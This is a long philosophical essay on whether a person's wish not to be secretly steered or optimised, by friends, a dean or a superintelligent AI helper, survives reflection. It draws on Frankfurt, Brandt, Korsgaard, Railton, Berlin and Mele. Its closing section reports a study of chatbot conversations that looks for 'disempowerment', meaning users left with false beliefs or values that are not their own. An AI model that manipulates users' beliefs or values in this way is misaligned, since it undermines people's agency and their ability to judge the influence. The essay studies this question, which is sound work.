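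A simpler answer, suggested by a reader, is that the preference is about what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less. B would have given you the same amount and C wouldn't. People often care about this sort of thing. A woman who gets a promotion would be dismayed to learn that her boss had promised her father he would promote her however she performed, even if she had performed brilliantly.

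This makes the preference less peculiar, but a person could still hold it all her life without learning whether it was satisfied. She can't tell B from C by looking at one gift. She would have to see what happened in a bad year, or what other people got.

If you never learn which helper you had, your life under B feels exactly like your life under C. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this point in the comments on *Free to Optimize*, part of Yudkowsky's series on Fun Theory. Ord asked whether someone could be in the same brain state in two situations but be having more fun in one of them. Yudkowsky said yes, because by "fun" he meant what makes a life good. He thinks it matters whether the girl you love is a real person or a mindless puppet, even if you can't tell. Ord replied that this made more sense but that "fun" was a strange name for it.

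So preferring B requires rejecting the view that only experiences make a life go well, which many people already do for reasons like Yudkowsky's. But his puppet is a much easier case than the one he needs. A man who loves a puppet badly wants someone to love him back, and he doesn't have that. Under C, you worked just as hard as under B, earned the same and received the same gift. The two cases differ only in what would have happened if you had worked less, which you didn't. Even if we agree that facts we never notice may matter to us, we can doubt that this one does.

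### A helper who never has to act

In a famous example, the difference also lies only in what would have happened. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that someone is morally responsible for an action only if he had some alternative to it. He imagined that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to move him, but he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

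Jones could arguably have done otherwise by defying the threat and taking the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide, and he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him do it. Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black never intervenes.

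Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but this did nothing to bring about his action. Without Black, Jones would have acted in the same way and for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that Jones deserves exactly the praise or blame he would have deserved if Black had been absent.

If you earn a million dollars unaided, Helper A is in Black's position, because it was ready to step in but gave you nothing. It would be very odd to say that you didn't make that million yourself, so the critic exaggerates when he calls your attempt to steer your future an illusion. When A adds $250, we have to mention it to explain your total, but your work still explains nearly all of it.

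But Frankfurt's own paper gives the critic a reply. Frankfurt says that what action Jones performs "is not up to him". Jones gets the credit for what he did, but he had no control over whether it would happen. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control. You might therefore take full credit for your million and still complain that it wasn't up to you whether you would have it. Some people would also object to A for having so much power over them, even if A never used it, but that is a separate complaint.

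*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common response to Frankfurt, which is that Jones does have a small alternative, or "flicker of freedom". Black must be watching for some sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, perhaps a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given that sign. In Frankfurt's example the sign could be a twitch of the face, so this alternative doesn't seem worth much. Under A you have a better one, because its help comes only if you stop working, so you control whether you earn what you end up with even though you can't control the amount.

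Someone who wants her life to be her own work may decide on reflection that doing the work herself is enough, and stop caring what a helper would have done. She will still object only if she also wants the outcome to depend on her. Frankfurt's example shows that we can't justify this second wish just by pointing out that people want credit for what they do, though it doesn't show that the wish is a mistake.

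### "My utility function is not up for grabs"

When A's defender presses the point about the AI's reasoning, the critic answers, "My utility function is not up for grabs." A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much someone wants it. *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where the phrase became a slogan, explains that decision theory helps people win but doesn't specify what counts as winning. A one-boxer says she cares about what works, but that depends on what she wants, which may include more than money.

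A simple utility function can represent the critic's preferences. It gives every outcome one point per dollar, plus 10,000 points if the total depends on her effort. She gets 1,009,750 points with no helper, 1,000,000 with A, 2,009,750 with B and 1,999,750 with C. So she would turn down A, because an extra $250 isn't worth the loss of control, but she would take C if the only alternative were no help. Her preferences can't be circular, because every option has a single number. Sen (1997) makes a similar point about economics in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He says preferences may be sensitive to how a choice comes about, including who makes it, and that a theory of maximising can accommodate this, although standard models of rational choice would need significant changes.

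This shows that the preference is coherent, but not that she would keep it on reflection. Her preferences would be just as consistent if we replaced the 10,000 points with a million or with zero. People give up plenty of coherent preferences after a little thought. A man might consistently pay $50 extra to avoid sleeping on the thirteenth floor, then stop paying when he asks himself what he is afraid of. Perhaps people would give up the wish not to be optimised in the same way. One reader thought this wish evolved because people who didn't resist others' control would have ended up as slave labour.

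The LessWrong entry also allows an exception to the slogan, which is that people can be wrong about what they want. Tom might think he minds that his career wasn't up to him, but find that he only ever minded the secret. He has to reflect to find out, and he can't avoid this by saying that his preferences are not up for grabs.

Yudkowsky seems to accept this in an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why*. He says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. But he doesn't think this entitles him to build his preference into a powerful AI. He wants the AI's values to come from what all of humanity would accept in reflective equilibrium, where people's principles and particular judgements agree. He expects that people would want to steer their own lives, but he leaves that for them to decide on reflection.

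### Rules instead of favours

Yudkowsky suggests that the best help might be a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. His model is gravity. People learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly, instead of praying for an exception as they would to a god who might grant one. In the earlier post, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears when nobody needs it.

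He got the idea from courts, which follow earlier decisions even when a judge could now think of a better one, so that people can predict how courts will rule and plan around it. He thinks modern legal systems fail this standard because nobody can know all the rules. In the comments, he proposes that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month. Another reader applied the idea to welfare, saying that if he lost his job, he would rather get a fixed weekly payment than have an official decide how much he deserved or how much he could have before it made him lazy.

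A reader also pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made this argument earlier. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) says that under the rule of law a government binds itself by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how it will use its power. He compares this to putting up signposts instead of telling people which road to take. One of his reasons is that only the people on the spot fully know their circumstances. This reason wouldn't apply to an AI that knew you better than you knew yourself. But he also argues on moral grounds that a lawmaker who aims at particular results for particular people is choosing their ends for them.

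Fixed rules don't solve the problem on their own, though. Suppose A publishes its policy and promises that anyone who earns less than $1,000,000 will receive the difference. Everyone can understand this rule and plan around it, but working harder still gains them nothing unless they earn more than a million. Announcing the rule may even make the motivation problem worse, because everyone now knows about the help. Yudkowsky needs rules like B's, under which people get more when they do more. Hayek would probably reject A's rule too, because it aims directly at how well off people are.

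It is also unclear whether a helper who can predict everything could provide rules without also choosing outcomes. Hayek thinks the most important mark of a good general rule is that its makers don't know whom it will help. If the state could foresee exactly how each law would affect each person, he argues, choosing a law would mean choosing their futures and leaving them no choice.

That goes too far. B can know that you will earn $999,750 without making your work pointless, because each dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. But suppose B chose to give everyone a flat million instead of half a million because it foresaw that you would then end up with exactly $1,999,750. If it had foreseen you earning less, it would have picked a more generous rule. To a one-boxer, at least, B would then be equivalent to C, except that it acts through a rule. To avoid this, B would have to choose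 its rule without considering where you in particular would end up. A's defender describes something similar when he complains that the critic would accept the same $250 from an AI that had predicted the final outcome in less detail, which the critic doesn't deny.

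## What do the main tests of reflection say about the preference?

Suppose Tom's dislike of being steered began with his father, who chose his clothes, his school subjects and, as far as he could, his friends. At fourteen, Tom promised himself that nobody would do this to him again, and when Ruth confesses, he feels fourteen again. He wants to know whether he would still mind being steered if he thought it through properly.

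David Hume held that reason can fault a desire only if it rests on a false belief or on a mistake about how to get what one wants. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, if Tom has his facts right about Ruth, he has nothing else to check.

### Exposing the desire to the facts

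Richard Brandt thought that facts could do more than this. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information. The person must do so "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time" (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). A desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive this, and rational otherwise. The person doesn't have to know everything, only "all available relevant information" (quoted in Velleman 1988), which is roughly what he could learn from the science of his day and publicly accessible evidence.

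Brandt applies the test to things a person wants or dislikes for their own sake, so Tom again has to set aside the risk that Ruth might have been wrong. The test also can't rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques, so Ruth couldn't help by telling Tom he was being childish.

The test relies on a theory of how people learn to want things. Tom may have learned to hate being steered because it always came with humiliation. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes three ways Brandt thinks we can unlearn such responses. We can pair whatever triggers the response with an opposite experience, or encounter it without the old one until the response fades. We can also remind ourselves how the thing in front of us differs from the thing it resembles, which is the most important method for Brandt. Tom would picture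 his father forbidding him to study art, then picture Ruth inviting him to dinner, and notice that he could have said no to Ruth. After doing this fifty times, he might no longer be angry.

Brandt describes four types of mistaken desire, and Tom's could belong to any of them. The first type rests on a false belief. Piper's example is someone who wants to be a stockbroker to please his parents, then finds out they care more about his happiness than his financial security. Tom may wrongly believe that Ruth thought he was incapable of deciding for himself. The second type comes from culture or advertising instead of experience, as when people look down on a job they would enjoy. Tom may have picked up the idea that only weak men take direction. The third type generalises from an unusual case, as when a single bite leads to a fear of all dogs. Tom's father may have been unusually bad at steering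 people. The fourth type comes from severe early deprivation. A drive for power may come from a powerless childhood, and Tom's promise at fourteen looks much like this.

In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences*, Brandt (1998) gives a longer list of the defects a preference can have, one of which is coming from the suggestions of teachers. This defect could also count against a willingness to be steered. A woman who doesn't mind other people arranging her life may have learned that attitude at a school that praised her for doing as she was told.

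So Brandt's test might or might not extinguish Tom's preference. Piper doubts that reflecting on where a desire came from reliably weakens it. A rich man who thinks about his early poverty may congratulate himself and want wealth even more. Similarly, Tom may decide that his father taught him something true about having somebody else run your life, and that people with gentler fathers never had to learn it.

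The preference may also be too deeply rooted to shift. Brandt accepts that some likes and dislikes learned firmly at an early age will resist any treatment, and he counts them as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. It would make an alcoholic's desires rational if he keeps drinking even though he fully understands that drink has lost him his family and his job. It would also make Tom's resentment irrational if his father was mildly overbearing and the resentment fades when he thinks about it, but rational if his father was brutal and the resentment never fades. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that information doesn't affect at all, so that Tom's resentment wouldn't count as rational just because it persists.

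The opposite problem is that this kind of reflection could weaken almost any attitude. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper quotes Brandt's worry that a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother would count as irrational if we condemned every response that shrinks when we remind ourselves how it arose. Tom's fondness for Ruth would be as likely to fade as his resentment. So to call the resentment irrational, we need to show that it rests on a mistake, not just that it would fade.

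It isn't clear that it does. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him is mistaken, since most dogs won't bite him. Tom, though, isn't predicting that Ruth will treat him as his father did. He objects that they both picked a result for him and brought it about. Ruth was kinder about it, and whether Tom has missed an important difference or noticed an important similarity depends on whether the kindness or the picking is what matters. He can't settle that by repeating the facts to himself vividly. Piper thinks that what Brandt really offers is a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and that seems about right for Tom's purposes.

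### What Tom stands behind

Frankfurt's test concerns Tom's will, not his childhood. It depends on Tom's wishes about which desires to act on, which Frankfurt calls second-order volitions. Pomona College's notes explain this with Frankfurt's drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. When he acts on it anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be an addict.

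Tom could resemble any of them. He might snap at Ruth when he is angry and accept her help when he is tired, with no view about which he would rather do. He might wish the anger would stop spoiling a good friendship. Or he might want to be a man who minds being steered and acts on it. On Frankfurt's view, the preference is fully Tom's own only in the last case. If he wishes it would go away, it is more like a craving.

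But a second-order volition is also a desire, so we can ask whether Tom stands behind that one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Gary Watson objected that simply refusing to consider higher-order desires is arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his idea of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

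He came to rely instead on wholeheartedness, which requires no higher-level desire. Someone is wholehearted about a desire when he isn't divided about it, has examined his own mind, and has no inclination to change what he found. So Tom isn't wholehearted if he has stopped questioning his resentment only because he is sick of the subject.

Tom passes Frankfurt's test if he is wholehearted about his preference, whatever his father did to him. A nun who has vowed obedience and never regretted it also passes, though she has handed most of her decisions to someone else. The test can therefore show that a preference belongs to somebody, but it can't show that other people ought to share it, or even that it is a good preference for him to have, since a man can also be wholehearted about his vanity.

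Tom may also be disappointed by what Frankfurt implies about his career. Tom is as wholehearted about teaching as he is about resenting Ruth, so his wish to teach is his own even though she helped to produce it. Scanlon explains that the willing addict lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. He would take the drug even if he hated his addiction. Tom doesn't have this problem, because he could have left teaching if he had come to think it was a mistake. Like non-alienation and sovereignty, Frankfurt's test takes no account of how Tom came to want to teach.

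### Whether the preference can approve of itself

In her work on reflective endorsement, Korsgaard finds a different test in Hume. Hume noticed that we lose confidence in our understanding when we examine it by its own principles, but we approve of our moral sense when we examine it by its own standards. We think well of sympathy and of people who care about virtue. We also approve of our moral sense out of self-interest, since a decent life usually suits us. Korsgaard takes Hume to mean that a disposition has authority over us if we can endorse it from its own point of view and from the others that make up our nature, without having to find an independent moral fact that it matches.

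She finds a related idea in Bernard Williams. He doubted that we could vindicate ethical beliefs the way we can scientific ones, by showing that people came to agree on them because they are true. He also thought reflection could destroy ethical knowledge, because a people who had never questioned their ideas of honour or shame might be unable to keep using them once they did. But we can still ask whether people live well by their values.

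Tom's preference does quite well on both versions. In one, he applies the preference to itself by checking whether anyone steered him into having it. Nobody did, since his father wanted the opposite. A woman whose mother carefully trained her to defy everyone would have more trouble here. In the other, he checks whether the preference is in his interest, and it mostly is, since wariness is generally useful. It also makes him miss some good advice and be a rather prickly friend, so he might want to weaken the preference, but he would hardly want to lose it entirely.

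All this supports a general disposition, but Tom wants to know about Ruth. Korsgaard raises this difficulty against Hume. She imagines a lawyer who discovers that a dead client made a second, valid will, which leaves the client's money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer could easily suppress the will, but she disapproves of doing so. Hume can explain why it is useful for people to have such feelings. But if the lawyer knows that she has this feeling because honesty is *usually* useful, she may well wonder why it should stop her this time.

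Tom is in the same position. If he endorses his wariness only because it is usually useful, the endorsement doesn't reach Ruth.

Korsgaard concludes that a reflective person has to endorse her motives in the particular case, as she acts on them, and here she turns to Kant. Roughly, Tom has to ask whether he could will his principle as a law, and whether acting on it fits his practical identities, Korsgaard's term for the descriptions under which he values himself. One of these is being a teacher. Suppose his principle is that nobody may shape another person's beliefs or choices towards a result they have selected. He breaks it every morning when he tries to get his pupils to like fractions. He couldn't will it as a law without giving up the work he loves.

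Tom could adopt a better principle, that friends don't secretly make each other's major life decisions. He can accept this as a friend and as someone who wants to run his own life, and he can follow it in the classroom. Korsgaard's test therefore probably narrows the preference. Tom may still be able to condemn Ruth, but he would have to stop objecting to steering as such.

### What a better-informed Tom would want for him

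Other philosophers would consult an imaginary version of Tom who knows much more than he does. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's account, on which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors in his thinking. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

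In *The Moral Problem* (1994) and later papers, Michael Smith similarly holds that a person has reason to do whatever he would want himself to do in his actual circumstances if he were fully rational. Smith uses an example from Watson to show why the actual circumstances matter. A man who has just lost a squash match is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over while he is this angry, he will hit him. His rational self would therefore advise him to leave, and on Smith's account he has reason to follow that advice rather than do what his rational self would do.

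Smith also expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, there is one answer to how much someone in Tom's position should mind Ruth's scheme, and people who disagree about it haven't finished reasoning. Railton doesn't require such agreement, so Tom's adviser and Ruth's adviser could give different answers.

On either account, the preference can fail the test. Tom's adviser already sees everything Ruth could show him, so he doesn't need anyone to steer him. But he also sees that the actual Tom stops listening as soon as anyone gives him advice, and that Tom was drawn to law partly because his father despised lawyers. The adviser may think that only Ruth's dinners would have worked. Then he would want Tom to be steered, much as the rational squash player wants his furious self to leave the court.

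The adviser might even approve of Tom's preference and still want Ruth to frustrate it. Railton's account asks what the adviser would want Tom to *want*, not what he would want to happen to Tom. An adviser who foresees that a charming swindler will approach Tom in his forties may hope that Tom stays suspicious of people who try to manage him, and also hope that Ruth succeeds in steering him. So even if a fully informed version of Tom would want him to keep his preference, this is no evidence that Ruth should have respected it.

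A defender of the preference can reply that a person who knew everything could still care about running his own life, and not only about results. If Tom would still want the final say once he was fully informed, his adviser will count losing it as a real harm. The adviser might still decide that a lifetime of miserable work would have been worse, and the accounts don't specify how he would weigh the two. But they allow him to decide against Tom however strongly Tom stands behind his preference, which Frankfurt's test does not.

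### The "real self"

Isaiah Berlin worried about this kind of reasoning. His 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* distinguished negative liberty, which is being able to act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He admired the ideal of positive liberty but thought it had been badly abused. In his account, a man who feels torn between his better judgement and his appetites calls the better judgement his real self. Someone else, such as a party or a state, then claims to know what his real self wants, and can force him to do it while telling him that he is only obeying himself.

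Berlin objected to the claim that if something is for a man's good, he has really willed it all along, so making him do it isn't coercion. He didn't think it was always wrong to coerce people for their own good, or incoherent to say that they can't see what is good for them.

Ruth could easily say, "I only did what you would have asked me to do if you had known what I knew." But she is guessing. She can't consult Tom's adviser, and her guess matches what she already wanted. Even if she guessed correctly, it wouldn't follow that Tom had agreed. Railton's account concerns what is good for a person, and Smith's concerns what a person has reason to do. Neither Railton nor Smith says that the adviser can consent on the person's behalf. If the adviser would have wanted Ruth's dinners, they were good for Tom, but he still had no say in them.

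Berlin's worry also applies to Frankfurt, though less strongly. Frankfurt's theory allows us to say, in Rostbøll's words, that the unwilling addict "does not want to want to take the drug". Someone might therefore lock the addict up and claim to be carrying out his real will. But unlike the fully informed Tom, the addict can answer questions about what he wants, because his second-order volitions are attitudes he has now. He can tell us that he would still rather not be locked up.

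### Why listen to an idealised self?

People may not be able to become fully informed in the way these accounts require. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), points out that a person would have to know what many different lives are like for the people living them. Appreciating some of those lives takes traits and sensitivities that would stop the person from appreciating others. Rosati doubts that anyone could appreciate them all from a single point of view. Someone who could would be so unlike the actual person that the actual person could reasonably ask why this fully informed person's opinion should matter.

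David Sobel raises a related problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Someone who knows about the alternatives can't accurately experience some lives, such as the life of an Amish woman who has no idea what else the world offers. An adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at once, but Sobel doubts that she could recall what each life was like and compare them fairly.

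Tom's ten years in the classroom are an example of this. He was happy there partly because he thought he had found his own way to teaching. His adviser can only know what those years were like by forgetting what Ruth did. Once he remembers it, as he must to judge it, the years no longer feel the same. It isn't obvious which reaction is the informed one.

Enoch raises a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We usually have a good reason to prefer some people's judgements to others'. Someone with a working watch, for example, is more likely to be right about the time. But some philosophers think that things matter to a person *because* of his attitudes towards them. They can't say that a calm, well-informed Tom is more likely to be right about whether Ruth's steering was bad, because on their view there was no fact for him to be right about until he had an attitude. They need another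 reason to ignore the attitude he actually has. Otherwise it looks as if they only idealise people to avoid embarrassing results.

Sobel has replied that attitudes are attitudes towards something. If Tom is angry because he wrongly thinks Ruth lied to him, he needs correct information to react to what she really did. This is a good answer about facts, but it doesn't explain why Tom must also be vividly imaginative, consistent, or calm, since he could know exactly what happened and still be angry.

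Brandt's test has the same problem. He wanted only facts and logic to affect the result, but Sennett asks whether vividness, repetition and good timing are any more a matter of fact and logic than the relaxation Brandt excludes. Piper observes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's ideal favours analysis and self-scrutiny over spontaneous self-expression, but accepts this because rational discussion depends on it. It is also unclear what an "ideally vivid" presentation would be. Dr Shah's patient could vividly imagine ninety people going home to their families, or ten funerals. Both would be accurate, and he might make a different decision after each.

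Enoch's objection doesn't affect someone who believes there is an independent truth about whether steering is bad. She can say that calm and information help Tom see that truth.

### When fair procedures disagree

Suppose we agree that Tom should reflect while calm, well informed and free from pressure, and he takes a year off to do it. He has one pile of memoirs by the children of controlling parents and another of histories and psychology books that show how much of anyone's character comes from other people. If he starts with the memoirs, he may recognise Ruth in them and later read the second pile as a set of excuses for her. If he starts with the second pile, he may decide that everybody gets steered and that the memoirs are really about cruelty. He reads the same books in either case and believes nothing false. The order was an accident, and it would be hard to argue that either one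 is fairer.

Letting Tom choose how to reflect may not settle the question, because he may be as torn about that as he is about Ruth, and his choice could itself be a mistake. A man who deeply distrusts other people's influence may decide to reflect alone and ignore everyone's arguments, and he will probably remain as distrustful as before. We also can't use the method Tom would choose after reflecting well unless we already know what reflecting well involves. It doesn't help much if Tom approves of a method after using it, since even a year of reading that turned him into a fanatic about independence would leave him glad he had done it.

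Nobody knows whether the differences would disappear if Tom thought for long enough, but he can learn something even from partial agreement. If he is angry because he wrongly thinks Ruth despised his judgement, Brandt, Korsgaard and the ideal advisers all give him reason to drop that part of his anger. Frankfurt's test doesn't strictly require this, but few people stay wholehearted about a grievance after learning that the offence never happened. And if nearly every sensible way of reflecting leads Tom to stop minding that his friends choose the restaurant, he can be fairly confident in that conclusion too.

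Where the tests disagree, whether a reflective person would keep the preference depends on what kind of reflection we mean, and it is hard to find a neutral way to choose. Frankfurt and Korsgaard leave the decision with the actual Tom, while Railton and Smith give it to a better-informed adviser. Someone who badly wants the final say over his own life will find the first approach more natural, but he was trying to decide whether to go on wanting that. Someone who already cares only about results will see no reason not to defer to the adviser. Neither can convince the other by citing the result of the test he prefers.

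Tom could still sensibly adopt one of these methods. If he is unsure whether he minds being steered, he has little to lose by accepting the result of a careful process, but if he is very sure that he minds, he has more to lose and might reasonably distrust a process that would change his mind. Ruth has a harder time justifying what she did. She wanted to say that she acted as Tom would have wanted if he had thought it all through, but he may have reached different conclusions depending on how he thought it through, including that she should cancel the dinners.

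## Can reflection be trusted if it was itself manipulated?

Suppose Tom's resentment upsets Ruth and she decides to change how he feels. She starts inviting him to dinner with several people she knows who are grateful that their parents or friends quietly arranged their careers. She sees her pricklier friends on other evenings, and she brings up what she did only when Tom is rested and cheerful. After six months, he tells her that he has thought it over and no longer minds. He is calm and knows exactly how he became a teacher, but he doesn't know why Ruth arranged the second round of dinners.

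People who steer others often count on them to approve of the influence after it has changed them. Parents say "you'll thank me later", and sometimes they are right. But if the influence also produced the thanks, it is hard to see how the thanks could justify the influence.

### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a well-known example of this problem. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth works less because, after years of careful thought, she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann and hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. The psychologists then secretly give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she examines her new life, she approves of it as thoroughly as Ann does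 of hers.

The dean can't defend the scheme by pointing out how happy Beth is with it, because her approval shows only that the psychologists did their job properly. If they had given her a passion for gardening instead, she would have approved of that.

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) adapts a later, more violent version of Mele's story in which Beth notices that something is wrong. Beth is an exceptionally sweet person who worked for years to stop being self-centred and somewhat cruel. Chuck tortured animals as a boy and trained himself out of feeling guilty about it. While Beth sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, so she thinks about it and finds that it fits her new values perfectly. She decides that morality is a system for weaklings and that she has finally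 seen through it. Then she kills George without any reservations.

Beth's memory and surprise lead her to reflect, but she can only reflect with the values she now has, and the result feels to her like an insight. Thinking harder wouldn't necessarily help. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) argues that a manipulator needn't damage the victim's ability to reflect, in response to the suggestion that victims of mind control can't examine their implanted values. The manipulator can make the new values so central to her identity that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judges the values themselves.

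1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes Beth, who, after being manipulated, wants to study and also wants to want to study. She therefore passes any test that looks only at her present attitudes. Yet many people think she isn't responsible for what she then does, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that endorsing a desire is enough for responsibility.

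In a passage that Cyr quotes, Frankfurt says that a manipulator may give a person "a new character", and that she is then morally responsible for the choices she makes because of it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thought it irrelevant whether they include other people's designs. Cyr defends him by arguing that anyone who ever acts freely must do so for a first time, and that she then acts from a character she had no control over, so this lack of control can't rule out freedom. Cyr does allow that Beth is less free than an ordinary adult.

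Even if Frankfurt and Cyr are right about this, their view doesn't support the dean's argument. They are discussing whether Beth acts freely and is responsible for what she does, while the dean wants to use her approval as evidence that the scheme was good for her. A witness who let a lawyer coach her may be fully responsible for her testimony, but the jury should still give it less weight.

### Looking at how the attitude arose

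Other philosophers think we have to look at Beth's history. Gerald Dworkin proposed that critical reflection must satisfy conditions of procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, this means reflection must be free from manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning, and internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance. The conditions don't limit what a person values, as long as she accepts it on her own. Ann can therefore be autonomous in devoting herself to philosophy while Beth, with the same values, is not.

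Dworkin later stopped requiring that an autonomous person identify with her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that he came to require, among other things, the capacity to ask whether she identifies with them. Beth can ask this, and she will answer with an enthusiastic yes. So only independence can distinguish her from Ann, and Dworkin needs to specify what it involves, because the phrase "unacceptable social conditioning" isn't much use until we know which conditioning is acceptable.

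John Christman tried to be more specific. As Weimer reports, his original theory was that an attitude is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have, and her approval wasn't due to a lack of rationality or self-awareness. Christman later revised the test so that the person has to imagine reflecting on the attitude in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it. The attitude is autonomous only if she wouldn't then feel alienated from it.

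The revised test works well for Tom. He knows about the original dinners and resents them, but he doesn't feel that his love of teaching is someone else's. He can keep his career and still think that Ruth shouldn't have arranged it. But if he learned about the second round of dinners, he might stop trusting his new tolerance, with good reason.

The test works less well for Beth. Weimer objects that a person's response to her history depends on what her mind is like now. Suppose Beth learns what the dean did. If she now values philosophical work above nearly everything else, she may be grateful that the dean stopped her from wasting her weekends.

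Beth could pass or fail Christman's test depending on whether the psychologists left her with a dislike of being manipulated. If they did, she would probably be horrified to learn what had happened and would begin to distrust her new values. If they removed it, the same information might not bother her. A thorough manipulator would therefore remove this dislike first. People who rely on the test to find out whether someone has manipulated them have a reason to keep their dislike of manipulation, because the test works less well without it.

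Mele avoids this difficulty by looking at what actually happened to Beth, whatever she would think of it now. According to Weimer, Mele says that a value isn't authentically a person's own if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and this left her practically unable to get rid of it. These capacities include being able to assess and revise her values. What the dean did bypassed Beth's capacities completely. The way Tom came to love teaching didn't bypass his, because he listened to the teachers Ruth introduced him to, thought about what they told him, and could have left the profession at any time. So a condition that rules out what the dean did may still allow what Ruth did.

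Tom could still think after both rounds of dinners, but in the second Ruth chose the evidence he would use to judge her own behaviour. A condition that only forbids bypassing his ability to think would not exclude this.

### The regress

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, a manipulated or oppressed person's judgements about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires themselves, so we would have to test those judgements too. This leads to the same regress that troubled Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires.

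The usual answer is to stop asking for further approvals and put conditions on how the person reflected. This does stop the regress, because whether Ruth picked the dinner guests is a fact about the past that doesn't depend on Tom's approval, so there isn't another attitude to test.

A different regress goes back in time. If Tom can reflect freely now only because he earlier had control over what he would be like now, then he must also have had control before that, and so on back past his birth. Cyr uses this to argue that we shouldn't require people to have made themselves. But historical conditions don't have to require that, and Cyr notes that some philosophers require only that certain things did *not* happen to the person. Tom can meet such a condition even though his parents, his school and a great deal of luck made him what he is. Those philosophers then need to explain why a dean's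 scheme counts against a value when an ordinary upbringing doesn't.

Tom also doesn't have to know that he satisfies this condition. Cyr points out that hardly anyone can trace exactly where their values came from, so requiring people to do so would be too strict. It seems reasonable for Tom to trust his reflection, as he trusts his memory, until he finds a specific reason not to, such as the second round of dinners.

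### How much is approval worth?

After-the-fact approval isn't always worthless. Whether it is evidence that some steering was good depends on how likely people are to approve of good steering compared with bad steering. Suppose that nine in ten people whom someone steered well later approve of it, and that three in ten people whom someone steered badly do too. If a person approves, the odds that the steering was good go up by a factor of

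P(approves | good) / P(approves | bad) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

The dean's psychologists can make Beth approve of any values they like, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Ruth's case is in between. She couldn't make Tom approve of just anything, but by choosing cheerful company and good evenings she made him more likely to approve even if she had done something wrong. If he had still resented her after six months, his resentment would have been stronger evidence that she had done something wrong than it was on the night she confessed.

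This calculation assumes that steering can be good or bad for someone whether or not they approve of it. The problem is bigger for someone who thinks the person's own later judgement makes steering good. Sunstein has often defended nudges on the grounds that they should make people better off as judged by themselves. He and L. A. Paul, a philosopher who works on experiences that change what people care about, examined what happens when a nudge shapes the preferences by which people judge it. In some of these cases, people will approve whichever way they were steered.

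For example, suppose Tom has offers from a village school and a large city school. Whichever one Ruth steers him to, he will come to love the village's quiet or the city's bustle and be glad he isn't at the other. So she can't choose between the schools by asking which one he will thank her for. She can still use his future approval to rule out some options, such as law, which would have made him miserable.

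### Thumbs up for a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) includes data on how people rate an influence while they are under it. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their values.

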